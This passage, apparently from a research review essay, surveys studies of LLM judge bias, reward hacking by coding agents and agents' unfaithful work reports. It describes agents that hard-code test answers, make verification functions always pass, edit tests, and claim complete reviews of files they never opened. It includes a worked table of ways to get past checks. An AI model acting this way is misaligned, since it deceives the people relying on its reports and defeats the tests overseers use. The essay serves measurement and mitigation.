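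With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed only on grammar and punctuation, where both rose steadily. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or declined.

Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and none of the history, gave scores close to the human ones, so the model wasn't simply a bad grader. The judge's scores differed from the human ones when the judge and the writer could both see the same earlier rounds, but the difference was not statistically significant when one of them saw more than the other. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model with the same context misread the grading rules in the same way, so the writer makes the changes that the judge overrates. With 23 essays in each condition, the details could be chance. GPT-4 showed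 less inflation, and people did rate the later versions of its essays higher.

Newer models have a related weakness when they review code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the same code changes in a new conversation and as a follow-up to the model's own earlier message. The models gave higher ratings in the follow-up, mainly to changes that didn't work, so they were worse at telling good code from bad. A coding agent that reviews its work at the end of a long session is in the same position as the models in the follow-up, and doing the review in a new conversation is an easy precaution.

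Revising can also make the work itself worse. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B gradually became less accurate as it revised its own solutions. When the model instead made separate attempts and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose steadily. A revision starts from a draft that may contain an error, which a separate attempt might avoid. GPT-OSS-20B was among the models most affected by errors in earlier drafts, so others may lose less accuracy.

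### Whether models favour their own answers

A new conversation removes the history, but the judge may still prefer the kind of answer it would have written. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one.

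A model that writes the best answers should rank itself first, so a high rank isn't evidence of bias. The researchers instead compared two rankings of the same answer:

bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, the bias is 2 places. All eight models had a positive bias, with an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

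No doctor ranked these answers, so we can't tell which judge was right about any one of them. But the models can't all have been right about themselves, because the average place in a ranking of eight is 4.5, and Ansari and colleagues' figures imply that the models ranked their own answers about 3.4 on average.

The size of the measured bias is a poor guide to which judge is the most biased. Claude Opus 5 has a measured bias of only 0.97, but this could hardly have been larger, because it nearly always ranked its own answer first and the other judges ranked that answer second on average. The two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers, so if they ranked somewhat at random, their own answers would move up from the bottom towards the middle, which would look like favouritism. Random ranking can't explain the bias of the two OpenAI models, which ranked their own answers close to the top while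 the other judges placed them around the middle.

Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, so the models were probably responding to style or content rather than to a name. A model presumably tries to write what it would rate as a good answer, and if its standards are unusual, it will rate its own answers higher than other judges do.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether judges still favor their own answers when the criteria are strictly yes-or-no and a program can check them, such as whether a piece of code passes a particular test. They counted how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of those by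 unrelated models, the ratio is 1.5.

On the coding tests, most of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct, more than any other judge's. It made few mistakes, but it was far more likely to make them on its own code. Part of the reason may be that a model that couldn't avoid a bug while writing will probably also miss it while reading. The effect was much weaker on a test of following instructions, where only two judges had a ratio clearly above 1. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias on that test but didn't remove it.

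Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pose the main challenge to this research in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They point out that a judge that can't solve a problem may be guessing, and will then often choose its own wrong answer over a right one it didn't write. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and tested whether the judge chose the replacement less often.

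A model's apparent favouritism towards its own answers sometimes disappears when its ratings of its own wrong answers are compared with its ratings of other models' wrong answers. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% and other models' wrong answers about 41%, so if anything it rated its own lower. On a set of open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers 43.5% and those of other models about 21%, which looks like favouritism. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, only 51% of the results remained statistically significant.

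Self-preference is real, but some of what earlier studies reported as self-preference was judges making mistakes on problems they found hard. Anyone repairing a self-grading system needs to know which of the two is causing the bad grades, because a judge from another company may remove the favouritism but won't reduce the mistakes if it finds the problems just as hard.

### Writing for the judge

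A judge's biases do more damage when something is searching for answers that score well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract-review system in which an optimiser, itself a language model, kept rewriting the reviewing agent's instructions and testing whether the score went up. Part of the score came from a judge that compared the agent's reasons for flagging a clause with a human reviewer's.

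This judge weighted certain standard terms heavily. The optimiser changed the instructions so that the agent began every explanation with a stock passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change. Most of Wahi's test sets had fewer than 20 cases and he ran each test once, so the percentages are rough. But a gain that large, without better detection, is hard to explain by anything except the wording.

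A judge's scores can become inflated even without an optimiser. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), best-of-n sampling was enough: when a judge picked its favourite of 16 programs, its scores rose above what the programs' test results justified. This happened with judges from several model families. Making the judge commit to its own solution first helped every judge that could solve the problems, but hurt the smallest one, which couldn't.

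The natural response is to give the judge better instructions. Wahi tried this with a second judge, which scored code quality from 1 to 5 and tended to be generous. It gave a 4 for robustness to a package that a human expert had given a 1 because the code never released memory and would eventually crash. It also called code that silently discarded every error "defensive".

With its original instructions, this judge matched the reference score on 25 of 54 projects. After each of four rounds of tighter definitions, score limits for known defects and step-by-step checks, it still matched only 23 to 25. In the sixth round, Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after, and it matched 28. He considers this the only change that worked. Three extra projects in a single run is weak evidence, though, and only 15 of the 54 reference scores came from people. The rest came from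 a model tuned to agree with them. The failure of the longer instructions is more useful to know about, since most people would try rewriting the instructions first.

Another option is to train the judge on its own mistakes. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built a relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which AI writers and AI reviewers of scientific papers evolve together. A reviewer that an earlier method had evolved to match human decisions accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. In the new system, whenever one reviewer replaced another, the AI-written papers the old reviewer had accepted became test cases, and later reviewers earned credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and about 30% of AI-written ones, and agreed with 80% of the human decisions.

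Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, but no human reviewer assessed the AI-written ones. The AI reviewer was rewarded for rejecting those papers whatever their quality, so it may just have learned to reject machine-written text. Iacob and colleagues also gave the papers from their best writer to four AI reviewers, which accepted 5%, 31%, 40% and 86% of them.

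## Stubs and hard-coded answers that pass the checks

A program can pass a test without doing its job, because the test covers only the cases in it. A test may still seem safer than a judge, since the expected output is set in advance and a well-worded explanation can't sway the result.

### Honest placeholders

Programmers routinely write stubs, or placeholders, for good reasons. Someone building an online shop may write a tax function that returns zero for now, so that colleagues can build the checkout page without waiting for the tax rules. Tests use stand-ins too, usually called mocks, so that testing the checkout doesn't charge a real credit card.

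A clearly marked stub usually stops the program with a "not implemented" error as soon as anything uses it, so it is hard to mistake for finished work. *A-JIT* (2026) describes Bosque, a programming language with a special "hole" expression for unfinished code, which lets tools find the gaps without relying on "to do" comments. A shop's tax function that returns zero is riskier, because the shop will run and charge people the wrong amount.

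Coding agents produce stubs that are risky because they look like working features. In one run of Anthropic's three-agent harness, the generator spent over two hours building a music production program. The program looked impressive, but its record button only switched on and off and didn't capture any sound from the microphone. The evaluator agent reported this as a stub, but a check that only tested whether the button existed and responded to a click would have passed.

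### Three tests and a fourth

Suppose an agent has to write a function that counts the vowels in a word. It can see three tests, which say that "cat" has 1 vowel, "queue" has 4 and "rhythm" has 0. This function passes all three:

```
def vowels(word):
    if word == "cat":
        return 1
    if word == "queue":
        return 4
    return 0
```

A fourth test with the word "banana" exposes the hard-coding, because the function returns 0 instead of 3. Showing the agent this test wouldn't help much, since it could add two more lines for that word. For any finite list of visible tests, a table of answers can pass them all.

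A table of answers isn't worth writing here, because a real vowel counter takes about one line. A table becomes more tempting as the real program gets longer. A working compiler needs thousands of lines, but a table still needs only one entry per test.

Hard-coding is one of several ways to get past a check. The table applies five of them to the vowel counter.

| Form | What the code does | What it gets past | What exposes it |
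|---|---|---|---|
| Empty function | Nothing | A check that the function exists and runs | Any comparison with a correct answer |
| Invented data | Returns a random number from 0 to 4 | A check that the answer is a small whole number | A few comparisons with correct answers |
| Special-casing | Counts a, e, i and o, with an exception for "queue" | All three tests, and "banana" as well | Another word with a "u" |
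| Memorised answers | Looks up each test word in a table | All three tests | Almost any new word |
| Weakened check | Anything, because the comparison always succeeds | Every test that uses the comparison | An untouched copy of the tests |

Special-casing can be harder to catch than a full table, because most of the function is real.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a batch of small tasks in separate files and left one file empty. They told the models that the grading code would only loosely check that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing, read the grading code, and made up a summary.

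Models that can edit or write the code that tests them sometimes weaken the checks. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model in training had made a function called "verify" always return true instead of writing the real one. The model also learned to quit the program before the tests could run, which the training system counted as a pass.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) lists what a model did when it could overwrite the function that tested its solutions. Sometimes it left the function empty or printed the expected values without comparing them. It also wrote comparison helpers that never reported a mismatch, and tests that matched its own wrong answers. The researchers kept a separate category for solutions that were correct even though the model had overwritten the tests, so a weakened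 check doesn't prove that the solution is wrong.

### Missing proofs in Lean

Mathematicians who write proofs for a computer to check need placeholders too. In Lean, a widely used language for such proofs, the word "sorry" stands for a missing proof, and Lean accepts it as a proof of any statement. Someone planning a long proof can state ten lemmas, write "sorry" under each, confirm that the main theorem follows from them, and then prove them one at a time.

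Lean compiles a file that has "sorry" in place of a proof and only prints a warning, so a count of files that compile would include unproved theorems. Searching a file for the word isn't enough, because the gap may be in a lemma from another file. A better check is the command `#print axioms`, which lists every unproved assumption that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. Any "sorry" among them appears as `sorryAx`. The list also includes any axioms that somebody has added, which could take the place of a missing proof just as "sorry" does. The command can't detect whether somebody has weakened a theorem to make it easier to prove.

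Most programming languages have no equivalent. If a billing function relies on a date function that relies on a stub, the billing function's code and test results may not reveal the stub.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far software can fall short of its specification while passing the tests that the agent can see. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent gets a written specification, starter code made of stubs, and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run while it works.

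The visible tests check one feature at a time. The held-out tests, 93 per task on average, use the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in a single query. The specification says that people will combine the features, and the reference version passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues define a reward hacking gap:

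gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever model they used, but their scores on held-out tests varied widely. Models that do better on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, tended to have smaller gaps between the two scores, though even the strongest had some gap. A team that switched to a cheaper model might therefore see no change in its visible test results while its software got worse. Even with a strong model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods in the study.

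The worst gaps grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. But size only weakly predicts the gap for any single run, with an R² of 0.21.

Part of this growth may come from the larger tasks having fewer visible tests for their size. Short and long tasks both average a little over 50 visible tests, but the long ones need about nine times as much code. The short tasks therefore have one visible test for about every 100 lines, and the long ones have one for about every 850. The study can't separate the effect of length from the effect of sparse testing, but real projects have the same problem when their tests don't keep up with their code.

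### The 2,900-line table

One task was to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their output in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" calculated a fingerprint of each program it received, looked up the recorded output, and produced code that printed it. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

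Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search method built on whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it chose the table. It would have kept the real compiler if it had used the held-out tests to choose.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Far more often, the agent wrote real code for each feature, but the features didn't work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table, because the two features didn't share a record of the column names.

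Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad because a hurried but honest programmer could have written that database. The gap is also zero for a program that fails every test, so it means little without the visible score.

To check whether the agents had merely lacked information, the researchers added visible tests that combine features. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could do that work once the tests required it. On the C compiler the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. The agents on those tasks probably found the combinations hard, which better visible tests don't fix.

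A gap between visible and held-out scores can come largely from the choice of tests, even when a program contains no memorised answers. One example is a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, outside SpecBench. Its developers had checked it against GCC's collection of over 900 test programs, all of which it passed. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It mostly failed by accepting invalid programs, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The GCC collection checks only that valid programs run correctly, so it doesn't test whether a compiler rejects invalid ones.

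Even the 83.3% pass rate overstates how well the compiler does on unfamiliar tests, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the collection its developers had used. If the compiler passed all of those 150, it passed about two-thirds of the rest.

### Faster code that saves no time

An appendix to *SpecBench* contains an earlier study by the same team, in which agents spent 100 steps trying to improve code that already worked. In 43 tasks, they tried to speed up a kernel, a small routine that performs one operation on a graphics chip. The agents saw how fast the kernel ran on its own, and the researchers separately measured whether a whole AI model trained faster with it. In ten other tasks, agents improved algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing, using a few visible test cases, and the researchers scored the results on a larger hidden set.

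In 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimisations, the visible score improved but the real score didn't. For example, an agent could make a kernel faster by switching off gradients, the quantities a model needs to learn, which would make the kernel useless for training.

An honest improvement can get the same label, though. If an operation takes 2% of the training time, doubling its speed saves only 1%, which ordinary variation between runs could hide. So the 73.8% is a better measure of how often the visible speed-up was misleading than of how often the agents faked one. As the agents continued, the difference on the kernels between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real one rose from 26.4 points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

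Zhao and colleagues also tried self-critique, in which the model reviewed its changes and scores at certain points, judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark, and carried any warning into later steps. The table shows how often a visible gain came without a real one, averaged over three models.

| When the model reviewed its work | Kernels | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
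| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every big gain in the visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each big gain lowered the rate by 19 points on kernels but raised it by 21 points on algorithms. There is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps would help when 10% and 20% did not, so that result may not be repeatable. The reviews also gave the model no new evidence, so, like the judge of the signup page, it had to guess the real outcome from the work and the visible results.

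### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

When a program fails held-out tests, it is often unclear whether the agent took a shortcut or did its best. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this doubt by making the visible tests contradict the task. It modified tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. In one version of each task, one expected answer was wrong. In the other, the tests required two different results for the same input, as if one test required a vowel count of 1 for "cat" and another required 2.

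The instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent that followed these instructions would pass none of the tasks. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the short problems with one wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%.

The agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests, and some wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. Others kept a hidden count of calls, so that a function could return 1 the first time and 2 the second, or returned an object that compares as equal to anything. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

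GPT-5 and o3 cheated less when they had an acceptable way to give up. On the short problems with contradictory tests, strict instructions that told GPT-5 to stop cut its cheating rate to 1%, from 92% under looser instructions. On SWE-bench, a similar change only cut the rate from 66% to 54%. But when agents could end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate on SWE-bench fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

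Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored normal performance and kept agents from gaining by editing them, though agents could still write code that special-cased the tests.

ImpossibleBench is still used to measure hacking, as in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). Its tasks have no honest way to pass, so its hacking rates don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary work. More generally, models do seem to hack more when tasks are harder. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted hidden solutions and exploitable bugs in three text puzzles, and most of the five models they tested used them more often as the puzzles got harder.

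### A library that nothing uses

An agent can also pass every test with real, working code and still not deliver what it was asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild an interactive data table for a different web framework, as a library of parts that other programmers could reuse. Half the runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and half used GPT-5.5. A library shows nothing on screen by itself, so the 222 tests ran on a demo page that was supposed to use it.

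In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and wrote real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In another 12 runs, the agents could run the tests but not read them. One agent never ran them, and its library passed 161. The other 11 runs ended with 221 or 222 passes, but in seven of them the demo page implemented some features, such as sorting or selecting rows, that were missing from the library or present there but unused. One run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

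Ma and colleagues checked this by replacing parts of the libraries with functions that do nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. In a Claude run whose demo page did use the library, the same replacement made 12 of the 29 tests fail. The unused code in the GPT-5.5 run may have been good, but it contributed no more to the score than a stub would have.

They argue that this isn't reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and the agents couldn't see how they worked. I disagree. The tests were accurate for the behaviour they covered, but they didn't check whether the parts were reusable, and in most of these runs the agents didn't make them reusable. An incomplete proxy like this is one of the most common causes of reward hacking. The pattern appeared in five of the six GPT-5.5 runs with access to the tests and two of the six Claude runs, but only on a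 single task, so it is too early to say how common it is.

### "Conclusions Here"

Research papers can also contain stubs. In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments, and writes and reviews papers. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested it on ways to save energy in recommendation software. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and the other seven each became a paper, at an average cost of $6.

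By count, the system produced seven papers. Four had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated material or unfinished sections, including the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Four contained wrong or invented numbers. The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven, but it missed the absent sections and the flawed results. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, four of which human reviewers had accepted, so its rejection of the seven is weak evidence of their quality.

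Beel and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, one dataset and a simple template, so the failure rate is out of date. They were impressed that a complete paper of any sort cost so little.

Placeholder text does less harm than invented content because anyone who reads the page will notice the placeholder. Automatic counts can find other obvious gaps, but they can't detect an invented experiment. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports that 15 later papers from Sakana's system contained no figures, which a count can catch. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), papers from another automated system described additional experiments that the system had never run, although its instructions prohibited this. These inventions often appeared in secondary analyses, where reviewers are less likely to look closely.

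### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Agents can pass tests they have never seen and still produce code that a project wouldn't accept. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or an AI.

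Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR counts 68% as a score of 100%, so a model scores 50% if maintainers accept 34% of its patches. On this scale, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. METR concludes that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged.

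Perhaps few of these patches were stubs. Maintainers rejected some for poor style and some because they broke other parts of the program. Others passed the tests without fixing the reported problem, which is the failure closest to a stub. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

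In a smaller study the year before, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed human-written tests on 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks. METR staff reviewed 15 of the results and judged none ready to merge. Four had passed the human-written tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that these four needed another 26 minutes of work on average, compared with about 80 minutes for a person to do such a task from scratch.

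Tests that agents write can also fail to check the fix they come with. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes for slow code that agents had written and projects had merged. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests supplied with the fix also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix had done anything. Even so, 18 of the 30 fixes that the researchers measured made the code faster as promised.

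### Stubs in a growing project

A stub does more damage as more code depends on it. Suppose 2% of the functions in a program are stubs, scattered at random. A feature that relies on 5 functions has a 90% chance of avoiding them all, but one that relies on 50 has a 36% chance.

Tests may not reveal the problem, because programmers often test each part with mocks in place of the others. If the tests for the billing code use a mock that returns correct dates, they pass whether or not the real date function works. In the projects covered by *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), agents added mocks in 36% of their changes to tests, compared with 26% for other contributors. Mocks are often the right choice, but somebody also has to test the real parts together.

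Later work can make a stub harder to replace. For example, an agent might build an invoicing feature on the "convert dates" tool that returns whatever date it receives. The agent runs the feature and writes tests that expect the output it sees, including the unconverted dates. When someone implements the real conversion, the invoicing tests fail. The fix then looks like a bug, and an agent whose score depends on passing tests has a reason to undo it.

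Progress lists make this more likely. Once a harness marks "convert dates" as passing, the next session moves on to a feature not yet marked, and nobody has a reason to open the old file. The agent may repeat in its summary that the tool is finished. The owner of a project with five features can try them all in an afternoon, but when there are 500, people often read only the list.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 contributions by coding agents after projects had merged them. The odds that one later needed a fix were 1.62 times those for human contributions to the same projects, and agents wrote most of the fixes. When merged, the contributions that later needed fixes looked almost the same as the rest.

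## Reports that call unfinished work complete

People who read only a project's progress list depend on the agent that wrote it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now hand over a task, leave, and return to a report, which they use to decide what to review and accept. This saves them time. If an agent takes 400 steps overnight and a developer needs 30 seconds to check each one, a full check takes more than three hours, while the report takes a minute to read.

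### How a false "done" spreads

Agents that continue the work depend on the report even more than people do. A new session usually starts with no memory of earlier ones, so it relies on their notes. A subagent, which does part of a job for a main agent, returns only a short summary. An agent that reads "done" in the notes or the summary has little reason to check the work.

In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent added four items to a to-do list of six, then reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. It also wrote the wrong total to a file that recorded the project's state. When the user asked about the jump, the agent counted ten items. It then had to correct the file and deliver the correction, because an apology in the conversation would have left the wrong number in the file for the next session.

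*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an August 2026 study by the non-profit AI research lab Transluce, includes a worse case. An agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned product and save the answers in a file that later agents would treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer all 16 times. The agent made up a choice for each question, saved the file to the project, and presented a summary with a dozen of the user's supposed decisions. The user, who had never seen any questions, was confused. Later agents could not have told from the file that the decisions were invented.

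Even a careful report can become false when someone copies it into a task list. Another agent in Yang and colleagues' data tested whether a plugin would start, using a mock in place of the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported that the test passed with the mock and that nobody had yet checked the real program. A task list with one tick box per feature can't record the second part of that report.

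### Files that agents never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents report their work accurately when they could have finished it. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, each with 100 to 519 files to review. Three involve code: a security audit, an infrastructure review and a decision on whether to release a payments service. In the other two, the agent checks a collection of mathematical proofs or plans a software team's next few weeks from its backlog. The material for each task fits in the context window of each of the eight proprietary models. The instructions asked agents to report how they had scoped their review.

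A file counted as opened if the agent's tools returned even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, the twelve models still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

Another model then compared each final report with the list of unopened files. In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the agent misled its user by claiming the review was complete or by not mentioning the unopened files. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm that triggered no action, to see what the agents would miss.

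| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| It skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| It skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. These figures count defects, not runs, although one passage in the paper describes the difference as the risk of missing at least one defect.

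Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines, not because of the false claim. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the evidence and 1.8% when they hadn't. The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof task, where defects were harder to find. But their users knew the review had gaps and could decide whether to look further.

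The models misled users in different ways. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, but it did not mention the gap in another 54. It therefore misled users in about three-quarters of its incomplete runs, though it would rank as the most honest model if only explicit false claims were counted. The share of incomplete runs that misled users ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

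The agents had instructions to explain the scope of their review, so leaving out the gap counts as misleading, even though a good reviewer can search selectively and a one-page brief has little space for methods.

The 67.9% figure isn't an estimate of how often agents skip files in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading because agents didn't reliably show the behaviour on simpler ones. They also developed the tasks mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model or its relatives look worse.

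### Handing the files to subagents

Smyth and colleagues tested whether dividing files among several agents would reduce skipping, using six models in another 1,200 runs. The main agent had to use subagents in half the runs and do everything itself in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 600 | 600 |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that misled the user | 276 (81%) | 183 (94%) |
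| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Using subagents cut the total number of misleading reviews by a third, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Smyth and colleagues emphasise that incomplete reviews became more likely to mislead, but a user who wants fewer false reports would still do better with subagents, at least on these tasks. The benefit varied by model. Misleading reviews fell from 58 to 20 for GPT-5.6 Luna but rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 5, from 45 to 48.

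The percentage could be higher even if delegation didn't make agents less honest. Perhaps subagents finished many of the reviews that the main agent would otherwise have reported as incomplete. The main agent may also not have known about the gaps. Smyth and colleagues count everything the subagents read, but a main agent that sees only their summaries can't tell which files they skipped. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on a subagent's claims without checking them, so its final report can be false even when it accurately repeats what it was told.

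### Everyday coding sessions

The best evidence from ordinary work comes from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the session record and sorted the claims into four categories, with a few belonging to more than one.

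| What the agent got wrong | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What its work had achieved | 235 (69.3%) | Reported "Done" after sending a change to the wrong place |
| What it had done or observed | 45 (13.3%) | Reported 14 to-do items when there were ten |
| Causes and technical rules | 42 (12.4%) | Blamed one audio component for a silence without isolating it |
| Where its evidence came from | 28 (8.3%) | Called a new release healthy because the old one was running well |

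The most common problem in the largest category was that part of the work was missing. Other agents claimed their code would handle a situation it couldn't, or treated one successful step as proof that the whole thing worked.

Most of these agents had done real work. The one that reported "Done" had combined two versions of the code, passed 225 tests, and uploaded the result to the project's main repository. But the request under review was linked to a contributor's separate copy, so the change hadn't reached the place where the user needed it, and checking the tests wouldn't have revealed the problem.

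The 69.3% figure applies to mistakes that users noticed and agents admitted. Users can easily discover that a feature doesn't work by trying it. A wrong explanation of why a bug occurred could go unnoticed for months, so such errors are probably more common than the table suggests.

Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes, and in a tenth of cases the agent worked for more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the developer's reading, thinking and typing, so they understate the total delay. They also include some work that the agent would have had to do even without the false report, such as sending the change to the right place.

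Yang and colleagues also sampled sessions at random to see how common the problem is when nobody has complained. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. The researchers counted a claim as unfaithful if the agent's records contradicted it or didn't fully support it, so some of these claims may have been true. The study therefore doesn't show that 37% of tasks reported as finished were unfinished.

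Transluce got a much lower figure using some of the same data. It studied 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from its own staff's use of coding agents, and found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

The two figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts overselling as severe only if it is flagrant or has serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use. Miscounting a to-do list wouldn't qualify. In another case, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. This wasn't counted as severe because the user could check the link at a glance. A model judged each session, and another model then argued for the innocent reading of every severe case. The second step makes false alarms less likely, but it may also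 have removed some real cases.

The 37% figure is more useful to a developer deciding how much to trust a report, since even a minor false claim can misdirect the next step. The 1.8% figure better measures how often a false report does serious damage or looks like outright fabrication.

### Agents that build other agents

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build, extend or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. For two of these three kinds of task, they compared each coding agent's final report with the agent's actions and the feedback it had received.

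| | Reports | Contradicted by the agent's records |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

If contradictions were unrelated to claims of completion, all nine would fall among those 40 reports only about 1.6% of the time, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance. However, a checker also has less to contradict in a report of failure.

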